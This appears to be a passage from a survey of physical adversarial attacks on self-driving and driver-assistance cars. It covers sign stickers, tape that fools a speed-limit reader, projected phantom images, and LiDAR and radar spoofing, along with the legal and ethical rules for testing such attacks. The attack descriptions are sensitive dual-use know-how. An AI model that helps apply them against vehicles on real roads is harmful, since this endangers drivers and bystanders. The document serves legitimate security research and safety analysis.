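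As of December 2026, the exemption for security research runs until October 2027. Supporters petitioned in the summer of 2026 to renew it again (U.S. Copyright Office, *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*). On 28 October, the Register of Copyrights announced plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). If the Librarian of Congress agrees, security research will stay exempt until October 2030.

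### What the exemption permits

The current text of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* lets researchers break a digital lock on a device they have lawfully acquired, solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use the findings mainly to make such devices, or their users, safer.

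A university can therefore buy a car, unlock its software and study the neural network that detects stop signs. This matters because many published attacks assume full knowledge of the driving system. The exemption does not require the manufacturer to help, so researchers may still fail to extract or understand the network.

The exemption also does not cover supplying tools. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that such exemptions apply only to the act of breaking a lock, while other parts of section 1201 restrict making or supplying products for that purpose. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) criticised this limit when the exemption was new. The limit makes road tests harder to repeat, because a laboratory that has unlocked a car may be unable to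 give its unlocking software to another.

Many attacks on perception do not involve copyright law. A team that designs a pattern on an open-source network and displays it on a board beside the road does not bypass a digital lock, so it needs no exemption. The harm condition would not apply to that team either, because it applies only to people who rely on the exemption. Even for them, the wording leaves some doubt about whether the condition covers only the unlocking and analysis or also a later road test.

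The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US computer-misuse law, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. A researcher who owns a car is generally authorised to access the computers inside it, but not the manufacturer's servers or another company's robotaxi. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, and defined good faith in almost the same words as the copyright exemption, including the condition about harm. That policy does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the Act.

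### A braking test on a public road

Suppose a university team in California owns a self-driving research car and wants to make it brake for an obstacle that isn't there by placing a board beside a public road. The main danger is to the people in the car behind.

Suppose the test car is travelling at 30 mph and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The safety driver cancels the braking after the test drivers' average of 0.83 seconds. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The gap between the cars shrinks by

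$$g=\frac{a t_1^2}{2}+u\,(t_2-t_1)+\frac{u^2}{2b}\approx 2.1+3.3+3.1=8.5\ \text{metres}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the braking rates of the front and rear cars, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the two drivers' reaction times, and $u=at_1$ the speed the test car loses, about 5 metres a second. A driver following less than 8.5 metres behind, or about 0.6 seconds, would hit the test car. If the safety driver did not step in and the car braked to a halt, the driver behind would need about 28 metres, or two seconds. The team can't choose how closely a stranger follows, so it would be hard to describe the road as an environment designed to avoid any harm.

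#### Testing permits

The team would need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The law behind it, section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, speaks of manufacturers, but the term includes anyone who converts an ordinary car into a self-driving one. A university can therefore apply. Germany and China also have permit systems:

| | California | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
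| Main rule | Vehicle Code, section 38750, passed in 2012 | Road Traffic Act, section 1i, added in 2021 | National trial rules for road testing, issued in 2021 |
| Who decides | State Department of Motor Vehicles | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Provincial or city authorities |
| Supervision | A driver in the driver's seat who can take over at once | A reliable driver or, for autonomous functions, a technical supervisor at the site | A safety driver who watches throughout and is ready to take over |
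| Financial cover | $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee | Compulsory motor liability insurance | At least 5 million yuan per vehicle in insurance or an equivalent guarantee |

All three systems are designed for testers who want the car to drive well. None of the provisions in the table specifically bans an attempt to make it malfunction, but an applicant has to describe the planned testing, and officials have wide discretion. California can withdraw a permit if it finds that the holder's testing poses an unreasonable risk to the public. China's rules also require thorough testing at a closed site first, so this team would have to start by trying the attack on a track.

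A research car may also need federal permission if the team's alterations stop it from meeting US safety standards. *Research and Development Opportunities Expand for US Vehicle and Equipment Manufacturers* describes how manufacturers and other organisations can seek temporary exemptions for vehicles built in the United States. Seeking an exemption adds paperwork but doesn't settle whether an attack is acceptable.

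#### Traffic law

Ordinary traffic law contains the clearest prohibition. California's Vehicle Code forbids stopping on a highway in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires it. Researchers who deliberately caused such a stop would have difficulty defending it as necessary. If they caused it knowing that cars were close behind, a prosecutor might also allege reckless driving, which the Code defines as driving with wilful or wanton disregard for the safety of people or property.

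The Code also prohibits attaching anything to an official traffic sign without lawful authority, as well as unofficial signs that imitate official ones. The stop-sign experiments described earlier would therefore be illegal on a California street unless the road authority agreed. An abstract pattern on private land might break neither rule, but its effect on the car could still be unlawful.

The road authority can remove much of the difficulty by closing the road. Shen and colleagues similarly reserved a dead-end lane for filming. But a road closed to the public is equivalent to a closed track for safety purposes, and the team would no longer be testing in public traffic.

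#### SAE J3018 and insurance

SAE publishes J3018, a set of recommendations for testing prototype self-driving vehicles on public roads. It covers how to select, train and supervise the safety driver (the "fallback test driver" in SAE's terms). It is voluntary unless a regulator, insurer or contract requires it, so on its own it adds to the cost of a test but does not prohibit it.

This test would still be unsafe if it followed J3018. As with an altered stop sign, the safety driver would have to let the fault develop before stepping in, and any added delay would leave less room for the driver behind.

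Insurance may be a more serious obstacle. The team could not lawfully test in California without $5 million in cover or an equivalent guarantee. Under section 533 of the state's Insurance Code, an insurer does not have to pay for a loss caused by the insured person's wilful act, but it must cover negligence. The team would have intended the braking but not the collision, so a court might have to decide which rule applies. Because of that uncertainty, an insurer could refuse the policy or charge heavily for it.

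People hurt in a crash during a test could sue, no matter who paid for the test. A driver who hits the car in front often bears most of the blame, but a court could decide otherwise if researchers had made that car brake for no reason. A testing permit does not protect its holder from such a claim.

#### University review

American universities send research on people to an institutional review board, which checks consent and risk. The Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs these boards, defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. The information must come from interacting with the person, intervening in their life, or using identifiable private records.

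The driver behind the test car might not count as a human subject under research ethics rules. The experiment would change the driver's surroundings and could injure them, but the team would be collecting information only about the car. An ethics board could therefore decide that the study involves no human subjects and leave it to the university's lawyers and safety staff. Recording the driver's reactions as well would make the road no more dangerous, but the driver would probably then become a subject, and the team would have to address consent.

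A similar gap appeared in 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on human subjects. After the volunteers protested, the researchers withdrew their paper on the experiment, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

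#### The manufacturer's disclosure policy

If the car came from an outside manufacturer, the team would also have to decide when to report the weakness. In 2015, opponents of the copyright exemption wanted to require researchers to tell the manufacturer first. The Register supported responsible disclosure but left the requirement out because opinions on the details were too divided. Since then, the terms of disclosure have depended mostly on each company's policy.

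A manufacturer's policy can remove some of the legal risk. Tesla announced in 2018 that it would not consider approved researchers to be accessing a car without authorisation under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they had registered the car and followed the company's rules. A company can waive only its own claims, so it can't consent on behalf of other road users or excuse a traffic offence.

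Companies also vary in how they respond. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* reports that some have been unreceptive and that good-faith researchers fear legal action, but it also describes a success at Peloton, the exercise bike maker. Peloton had fixed a privacy flaw before the firm Pen Test Partners published it in May 2021. A weakness in a self-driving car's perception may take much longer to fix, because engineers may have to retrain a neural network and check that the car still drives well everywhere else.

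### Conference ethics rules

Security conferences have some influence because academic researchers need to publish. USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work in every submission since its 2025 edition. Reviewers can reject a paper if they think the research was unethical, even if it was legal.

Much of the field's ethical thinking draws on the *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts principles from medical research to computing: respect for persons, a balance of benefits over harms, fairness in who bears the risks, and respect for the law and the public interest. Under the report, researchers should consider everyone their work might affect, including a driver in the next lane, and not only people who meet the Common Rule's definition of a human subject.

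Conference reviewers normally see a study after it is finished, too late to prevent a crash, so their rules work mainly by discouraging risky tests beforehand. A team that expects reviewers to object to a road test has good reason to test only in simulation and say so, as Chen and colleagues did in their ethics appendix.

### Bystanders who have not consented

Researchers could not ask every passing driver for consent, and a warning sign would give drivers little choice if they had no other route. The sign would also change the experiment, since people who expect a car to brake leave more space.

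One argument for testing on real vehicles is that untested weaknesses also endanger people who have not consented to the risk. If a roadside pattern can make a production car brake, anyone might use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation made this argument for the copyright exemption, and the 2015 Jeep recall gives it some support. A manufacturer may also be slow to act on a result shown only in simulation.

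The argument justifies finding the weakness, but it does not follow that the team has to look for it in public traffic. A test on a closed track can show whether a real car brakes at a real board, and the people at risk there can refuse to take part. To justify testing on a public road, the team would have to name something that a track test could not show and that was likely to change what the manufacturer did. In the braking test, a public road would mainly show how a stranger driving behind reacts, and calculations or a simulator can estimate that fairly well.

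Attack tests and ordinary self-driving tests both expose bystanders to risk without their consent. California lets companies test unfinished systems around the public, and some of those systems will make mistakes. Regulators justify this on the grounds that the company tries to prevent each mistake and has a driver ready to correct it. In an attack test, the mistake is the intended result, so each run is far riskier than a normal drive. A team could reduce the added risk by choosing an attack with a mild effect, such as a small drop in speed, and by using its own cars to keep strangers at a distance.

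Publishing a working attack can also create risk, because other people can copy it before the manufacturer has repaired the cars. The Department of Transportation's 2015 concern about the difficulty of fixing vehicles applies to published simulation studies as well as to tests on real vehicles.

### What manufacturers must test

Manufacturers have legal access to their own software, test tracks and engineers, so they could run many of these experiments more easily than a university. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements that manufacturers must meet before they can sell a vehicle. They need a certified system for managing cyber risks across their business. For each vehicle type, they must assess the risks, put protections in place and do "appropriate and sufficient testing" to show that the protections work.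 The approval authority, or a laboratory acting for it, then tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.

An annex to the regulation describes threats that every manufacturer must consider, mostly to servers, communications, software updates and stored data. These threats include false satellite-navigation signals. A printed pattern that fools a camera does not clearly fit these categories, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. The regulation does not prescribe a list of attacks to test or a pass rate, so whether manufacturers test such patterns on a moving car depends largely on their own risk assessment and on what the authority accepts.

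ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard from 2021, gives manufacturers a method for managing cybersecurity risks in vehicles. Engineers identify what an attacker could target, estimate how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is, and decide how to treat each risk. They then check the finished design, for example through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. The standard sets out a process rather than particular technical solutions, so two companies can follow it and run very different tests.

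Little of the resulting evidence reaches outsiders. Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer gives the authority a formal set of documents but can keep supporting material on its own premises if inspectors may see it. Neither the regulation nor the standard requires the company to publish its test results. Secrecy is sensible because a detailed report of a successful attack could help a criminal, but it also means outside researchers can't tell whether a manufacturer has already tried an attack on a real car, or how the car behaved.

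The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. An American university would have no general right to an answer if it asked a carmaker for evidence about a roadside pattern.

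## Attack tests on production driver-assistance cars

A university that gets no answer from a carmaker can still rent one of its cars and test it from the outside. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2025. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2023 stop-sign simulations, where they left tests on commercial cars for future work.

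All four cars had traffic-sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the dashboard. Among earlier papers on hiding or faking signs with printed patterns, Wang and colleagues found only two that included a production car. Each used a single car model and made one attempt per test.

### Ninety drives on a car park roof

The team rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. Shen and colleagues had already tried two of them, RP2 and SIB, on a simulated car. The third, FTE, was newer. The cars' software was closed, so the researchers could not tailor a pattern to it. Instead, they designed each pattern on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would also fool the cars, which is called a transfer attack.

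The team used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Only one car could recognize both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors for each pairing, there were 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives past the sign.

The tests took place on the roof of a multi-storey car park with no other cars or people. A human drove at the speed limit there, 5 mph. The patterns were not visible from any public road. The team worked on sunny afternoons and checked the brightness with a light meter, because light strongly affects how well a printed pattern works.

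| Car | Signs it can read | Attack runs | Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Remembered a sign for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 18 | 0 | No |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 36 | 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 18 | 0 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 18 | 0 | Yes |

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The attacks succeeded six times, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. All six successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition, where one version of RP2 and one of SIB each worked in three out of three runs. In the original papers, the same attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors they weren't designed for. FTE, whose paper reported success against an unnamed production car, failed in all 30 of its runs.

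With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, by the calculation used earlier for ten runs. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have changed little, since no combination gave mixed results and the camera had many chances to detect the sign on each approach. This argument is fair for the overall pattern but weaker for any single combination. Testing one car took more than two hours. The team estimated that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

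### Reading the dashboard

The test was safe because the car did not have to act on the sign. When an attack worked, the stop-sign icon did not appear on the dashboard, and the human driver kept driving across an empty roof. The method also needs no access to the car's software and works on cars that display stop signs but don't brake for them.

The researchers first had to learn when each icon should appear. A stop sign icon has to appear before the car passes the sign. The cars displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, where the limit takes effect.

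Researchers found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the sign's original location. C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only when they passed that location. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

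With such a memory, a single detection anywhere on the approach can defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the car has $n$ separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. The chances of hiding a real sign throughout, and of making a fake one register at least once, are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n},\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. Wang and colleagues filmed printed patterns outdoors and ran the footage through six public detectors. The hiding attacks worked in 39.1% of cases on average by the usual measure, and in 12.6% after the team allowed for memory.

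Memory does not explain the differences between the four cars, however. C2 was the only car fooled, even though it had memory and C1 did not. The detectors may have differed, but nobody outside the companies can check. The calculations also suggest that fake signs are the greater danger, but on the cars the team tested only hiding attacks.

The low speed, which protected the testers, may have made the attacks look weaker than they are by giving the cameras more time to detect the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with about four seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. These figures are only a guide, because the chances in successive seconds are not independent in practice.

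An icon on the display also doesn't show what a car would do at a junction. A car might display a stop sign without braking for it, or slow down because its digital map contains a sign that the camera missed. The roof had no mapped junction, so the test covered the camera without the map as a backup. Several earlier teams had gone further and let the car steer, brake or accelerate.

### Stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane

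*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, on the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model S. The team stuck a few small markings on the road at an intersection. The car mistook them for a continuation of its lane and followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic. Hiding a real lane line was much harder and took patches so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would notice them. The researchers concluded that the lane detector was good at finding damaged lines, but its weakness was that it also detected lines where there were none.

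Members of the lab and university researchers then studied this weakness more systematically in *Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues). They used the same software version and broke into the car's Autopilot computer to read both the camera image and the lanes the detector found in it. A search program altered the images until a barely visible marking produced a strong false lane. The team copied the marking onto a road with stickers and first recorded only the detector's output as the car approached. In the final test, they switched on automatic steering and let the car cross an intersection at just over 40 km/h. It moved 5.1 metres sideways and kept driving in the oncoming lane. This put the people in the car at risk, along with anyone coming the other way if the road was open.

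Tesla replied to the 2019 report that this was not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time", and gave The Register (2019) the same answer. Jing and colleagues disagree, calculating that the car moved the 5.1 metres in 0.918 seconds, while drivers need at least 1.2 seconds to react to something unexpected.

Their time is too short for a car that starts out driving straight. It would need a sideways acceleration of

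$$a=\frac{2d}{t^2}=\frac{2\times5.1}{0.918^2}\approx 12\ \text{metres per second squared}$$

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 3 metres per second squared, the figure used earlier for a sudden left turn, the car would take about 1.8 seconds. But a driver who reacted after 1.2 seconds would by then be 2.2 metres off course, probably already over the centre line. Tesla's answer therefore depends on a driver who is watching closely and reacts faster than average.

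Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the markings could change the car's behaviour, but did not mention any plan to fix this. It did fix the security flaws that had let the researchers into the Autopilot computer.

### A speed-limit sign and a strip of tape

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs could consistently make a commercial car's camera system misread speed limits in real driving. Researchers at the security company McAfee went further and let a car act on a false reading. They used two 2016 Teslas with a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology. They began with several stickers on a 35 mph sign and kept removing them until a single strip of black tape made the camera read 85.

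McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a drive in which the cruise control set its target to 85 mph and the car began to speed up. The article does not say where this happened. For safety, the driver braked well before the car reached 85. The main danger was to the people in the car and anyone ahead of it, and depended on how soon the driver braked. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that the cars had sped up by 50 mph. That figure was the difference between the actual speed limit and the 85 mph target, and the researchers did not let the car gain that much speed.

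The car adopted the false limit only when the driver first switched on the cruise control by double-tapping its lever. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that such an attack was "quite improbable" in practice until cars drive themselves. Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign, and Tesla would not fix that generation of cars, according to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*.

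McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which read the sign correctly in a few tests. By then, new Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed-limit signs at all. Wang and colleagues include the 2023 Model 3 among the cars with sign recognition, so Tesla must have brought the function back. The 2020 result therefore applies to an ageing group of cars.

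### Projected pedestrians and a painted wall

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested whether a Tesla Model X would brake for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, which radar should not detect because it has no depth. They got permission from the local authorities to close a road and drove towards the image at 18 mph. The car slowed to 14 mph by itself. There was no real pedestrian in front of the car to hit and no traffic behind it.

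Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues ran a second test on a campus road with the approval of the university's security department. As *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021) describes, they put a television in the road to stand in for a digital billboard and played an advertisement that showed a fake stop sign for half a second. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. Using a television let them avoid hacking a real billboard, which other drivers would have seen.

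Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) reports that in an earlier version of the work, the team also projected false lane lines that turned the car towards oncoming traffic. Tesla told the researchers it would not comment on the findings. Nassi and colleagues argue in *Phantom of the ADAS* that the detectors never learned to tell a real object from a picture of one, so the problem is not a bug that a small correction can fix. They suspect that the car trusted its camera over its radar as a precaution.

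That disagreement between sensors no longer arises in the same form, because by 2025 Tesla relied on cameras alone, without radar, as InsideEVs noted in its report on another test. In a video published on 15 March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTube presenter and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla at about 40 mph towards a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. Tangermann, in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*, reports that the car was on Autopilot and went straight through. A second car, equipped with Luminar LiDAR, passed the test, according to Deltia's Gaming.

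Critics said that Rober had not used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced software. One widely shared post, quoted by The Express Tribune, claimed that no driver assistance was on when the car hit the wall and that the video was meant to promote Luminar. In response to the first criticism, ZME Science said that Full Self-Driving also depends on cameras. It could plausibly fail in the same way, but different software can interpret the same image differently, so only a test could show whether it would.

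The doubt about whether the system was on is more serious, because a car that wasn't braking automatically would have hit the wall whether or not it was painted. A recording of the system's status up to the moment of impact would have resolved it. A more careful experiment would also repeat the drive several times and include an unpainted foam wall, to show whether the paint made the difference. Cars are unlikely to meet a full-width picture of a road in traffic, so the result is better evidence of the limits of cameras than of a practical attack.

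Using foam for the wall was a good idea because a light obstacle is unlikely to hurt anyone in the car, so Rober could let the car drive into it. McAfee's driver had to brake before the car reached 85 mph, so nobody saw how that drive would have ended.

### Closed software that keeps changing

Researchers who can't see inside a car's computer must either guess which patterns will fool the car or break into the computer. In the 2025 study, researchers guessed, and most of their attacks failed for reasons they couldn't determine. Jing and colleagues broke in and could see the lane detector's exact output. Such access lasts only until the manufacturer fixes the flaw that allowed it. Tencent Keen Security Lab got into the Autopilot computer through a flaw in software version 2018.6.1, which Tesla fixed in version 2018.24. The update protected owners but also kept other researchers from repeating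 the work in the same way.

Testing attacks on a production car is slow, even for researchers with the necessary access. Keen Lab had to wait at least a second for the car's neural network to return a result for each trial image. Many methods for designing attacks need an enormous number of trials, so the team had to choose one that needed fewer.

Updates also limit how long any result stays valid. A manufacturer can change the detector, the tracking or the braking without announcing it, and the same car may then behave differently at the same sign. McAfee spent 18 months on its project, and Tesla had dropped the camera from new cars before the results came out. If an attack fails when repeated, the manufacturer may have fixed the weakness, an unrelated change may have moved it elsewhere, or the light may have been different that day.

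Confidentiality makes these tests even harder to repeat. Wang and colleagues list five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but do not reveal which four they tested. They agreed to keep this confidential when they reported their results to the manufacturers. The agreement protects the owners of C2, but it also means another laboratory can't rent a C2 to check whether its stop-sign reader still fails.

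Most of these studies used only one or two cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that their four represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that all models from the same brand behave alike. Their results also give reason for caution, since one of the cars, C2, was vulnerable at stop signs but not at speed-limit signs.

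Driver assistance requires human supervision, so a manufacturer can accept that an attack works and still deny that it is dangerous, as Tesla did in 2019. To answer that argument, researchers would need to know how often an ordinary driver, with no warning, notices the false lane or the wrong speed in time. The drivers in these tests were members of the research teams and knew what was coming. Testing unsuspecting drivers would give a better answer, but it would mean deceiving them about a real danger while exposing them to it. A driving simulator could measure their reactions safely, although their attention may differ when they know they can't be hurt.

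## Attack tests on research self-driving cars on closed roads

A team with a research self-driving car installs the driving software itself, so it can read every detection and braking command. It still needs a closed road and something safe for the car to hit. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had both in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They aimed lasers from the roadside at the LiDAR of an approaching vehicle, and in some tests driving software controlled that vehicle.

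### How false laser returns mislead a LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out short pulses of laser light and times their return. The distance to an object is

$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time between pulse and return, halved because the light travels out and back. A return after 133 nanoseconds means that something is 20 metres away. Many such measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots, in which software looks for cars and people.

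A stronger laser aimed at the sensor can replace the real returns with false ones. An injection attack adds dots where there is nothing, so the software detects a ghost object. A removal attack overwrites the returns from a real object, so the software misses it. Some recent LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which blocks the kind of injection attack that Sato and colleagues used. Others mark their pulses so the sensor can recognise them, which makes removal harder. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

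Sato and colleagues list eight earlier studies that attacked a physical LiDAR. The sensor stood still in most of them. The fastest target moved at 5 km/h, and none of the targets was a vehicle controlled by driving software.

### Fast runs with a human driver

For the first part of the work, the team rented a private test road for its exclusive use. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack equipment stood beside the road, ten metres from the pedestrian, and began tracking the car when it was about 110 metres away. The team recorded four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h.

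The table compares two LiDARs, each with its own detection software. The AT128 marks its pulses, so the team used a more elaborate attack against it.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: found without attack | Livox Horizon: hidden by attack at 60 km/h | AT128: found without attack | AT128: hidden by attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
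| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise that the attack on the Livox sensor hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, so a car at that speed can't stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian any closer.

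The AT128 results are weaker than they look. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack. Under attack it also missed half the time, which suggests that the attack made no difference at that distance. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not fire. That doesn't explain why the detector did so poorly without an attack.

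Braking distance also depends on the car. To stop from 60 km/h in 20 metres, a car has to brake at

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{16.7^2}{2\times20}\approx 7\ \text{metres per second squared}$$

with no delay at all. A planner that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, as in the stop-sign simulations, would need about 41 metres. Against that car, an attacker would have to hide the pedestrian only until 41 metres, and beyond 40 metres the attack worked every time on both sensors.

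The team also made a ghost wall appear in front of the car while it was driving at 60 km/h. This attack targeted an older LiDAR, the VLP-32c, whose pulses follow a predictable pattern. Between 20 and 30 metres from the wall, the sensor registered an average of 1,016 false points.

All of these runs were open-loop, because a human steered and braked.

### An inflatable car at 5 km/h

In the second part, the open-source software Autoware.ai drove a PIXKIT, a platform for developing self-driving systems, fitted with a VLP-32c LiDAR. The vehicle started 40 metres from the attack equipment on a private road, again with nobody else allowed on it.

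To test removal, the team put an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV in the PIXKIT's path. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of the mock car. With the attack, the software never detected the obstacle and stayed in its normal driving mode, and the vehicle hit it. To test injection, the team projected a ghost wall onto an empty road. The PIXKIT stopped in front of the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Sato and colleagues do not report the number of runs or a success rate for these tests.

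The vehicle drove at 5 km/h in the removal test, to avoid damaging the site, and at 15 km/h in the injection test, the fastest the road allowed. A slow vehicle is easier to aim at, but the attack has to last much longer. A car covers 30 metres in 1.8 seconds at 60 km/h and in about 22 seconds at 5 km/h. A car at 5 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs only 14 centimetres to stop, so the attack has to keep the obstacle hidden almost until contact. The collision is therefore good evidence that the attack can be sustained, but it shows little about how the software would have behaved at higher speeds.

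Sato and colleagues think the same crashes are "very likely to be feasible" in fast cars. In their fast runs, detection failed until it was too late to brake, and in their slow run, a failed detection led to a collision. But for the removal attack, the fast and slow runs used different LiDARs, detection software and obstacles. The argument is stronger for the ghost wall, because the vehicle carried the same model of LiDAR at both speeds, but it applies only to vehicles with an older sensor of that type.

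Commercial robotaxis may also have their own defences. Before publication, the team reported its findings to companies that build Level 3 and Level 4 systems with LiDAR. It recommended that cars check whether a sensor is working and slow down if it isn't, since the removal attack leaves a scattered pattern of points that software should be able to recognise. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a later journal version, added work on detecting the attacks.

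### Protecting the people on the test road

The team watched the area to keep people away, followed the site authorities' advice, and gave protective goggles to anyone the laser might reach. It ran the software-controlled tests only at night. The fast runs used a real person as the pedestrian, but that person was outside the lane and a human drove the car.

Sato and colleagues say the team did not need approval from an ethics board because it analysed no data about people. A person stood beside a lane while a car passed at 60 km/h, but under the usual definition that person was not a research subject.

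The inflatable car made the collision possible. A soft target has to resemble the real object to the sensor being tested. The run without an attack also tested this, and the PIXKIT recognised the mock car and stopped. For LiDAR, the target only needs the right shape and a surface that reflects laser light. If the test vehicle also has radar and cameras, the target must also reflect radio waves as a metal car body does and look like a car in images.

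### A radar test with a driver carrying out the decisions

In *Who Is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), a team led from the University at Buffalo, attacked the radar of a Lincoln MKZ that the university had converted into a self-driving research car, closing the loop manually. This appears to be the radar study among the three real-vehicle tests in Shen and colleagues' survey.

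A radar sends a radio signal and calculates an object's distance from the delay before the reflection returns. Transmitters beside the road sent the car a copy of its own signal with a chosen delay, so the radar registered an obstacle that wasn't there. Several transmitters working together could also shift the apparent position of a real obstacle.

The team fed the radar's detections to Baidu's Apollo software, which decided what the car should do. The driver then moved the car accordingly, and the team repeated the process for the next step. For safety, it worked in an open parking lot at about 10 mph. There were five scenarios:

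| Scenario | What the radar falsely registered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | An obstacle 13 metres ahead of a waiting car | The software stayed put when the traffic light turned green |
| Hard braking | An obstacle 27 metres ahead, coming closer | The software chose emergency braking |
| Lane change | An obstacle 40 metres ahead, coming closer | The software moved to the next lane |
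| Multi-stage | An obstacle ahead, then a wrong position for a real vehicle in the next lane | The software changed lanes towards the real vehicle |
| Cruise control | A slow vehicle that disappeared, then a wrong position for a stationary obstacle | The car slowed, then accelerated towards the obstacle |

In the last two scenarios the radar placed the real obstacle 40 metres away at an angle of 6 degrees. That is a sideways shift of

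$$40\times\sin 6^\circ\approx 4.2\ \text{metres}$$

or slightly more than the width of a lane, so the software treated the path as clear. Sun and colleagues write that the car "would have crashed" at this point. They inferred the collision and did not let it happen.

Moving the car step by step reproduced one important part of a closed loop, because each decision changed the position from which the radar took its next reading. It could not reproduce the timing, because the driver followed instructions one at a time. Whether a car at speed avoids a collision depends on delays of fractions of a second in the software and brakes, which this test left out. Sun and colleagues also describe the hard-braking scenario at 50 km/h and the lane change at 30 mph, both about three times the speed in the parking lot. Those figures seem to describe the traffic situation in Apollo rather than the Lincoln's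 motion.

The Lincoln also carried a LiDAR and several cameras, but the decisions came from the radar's detections. A LiDAR would probably have shown an empty road where the radar detected a ghost, and the experiment doesn't show which sensor Apollo would have followed in that case. The Buffalo researchers continued testing on an autonomous vehicle over the next three years, according to the University at Buffalo (2024).

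### Stripes that change the apparent distance

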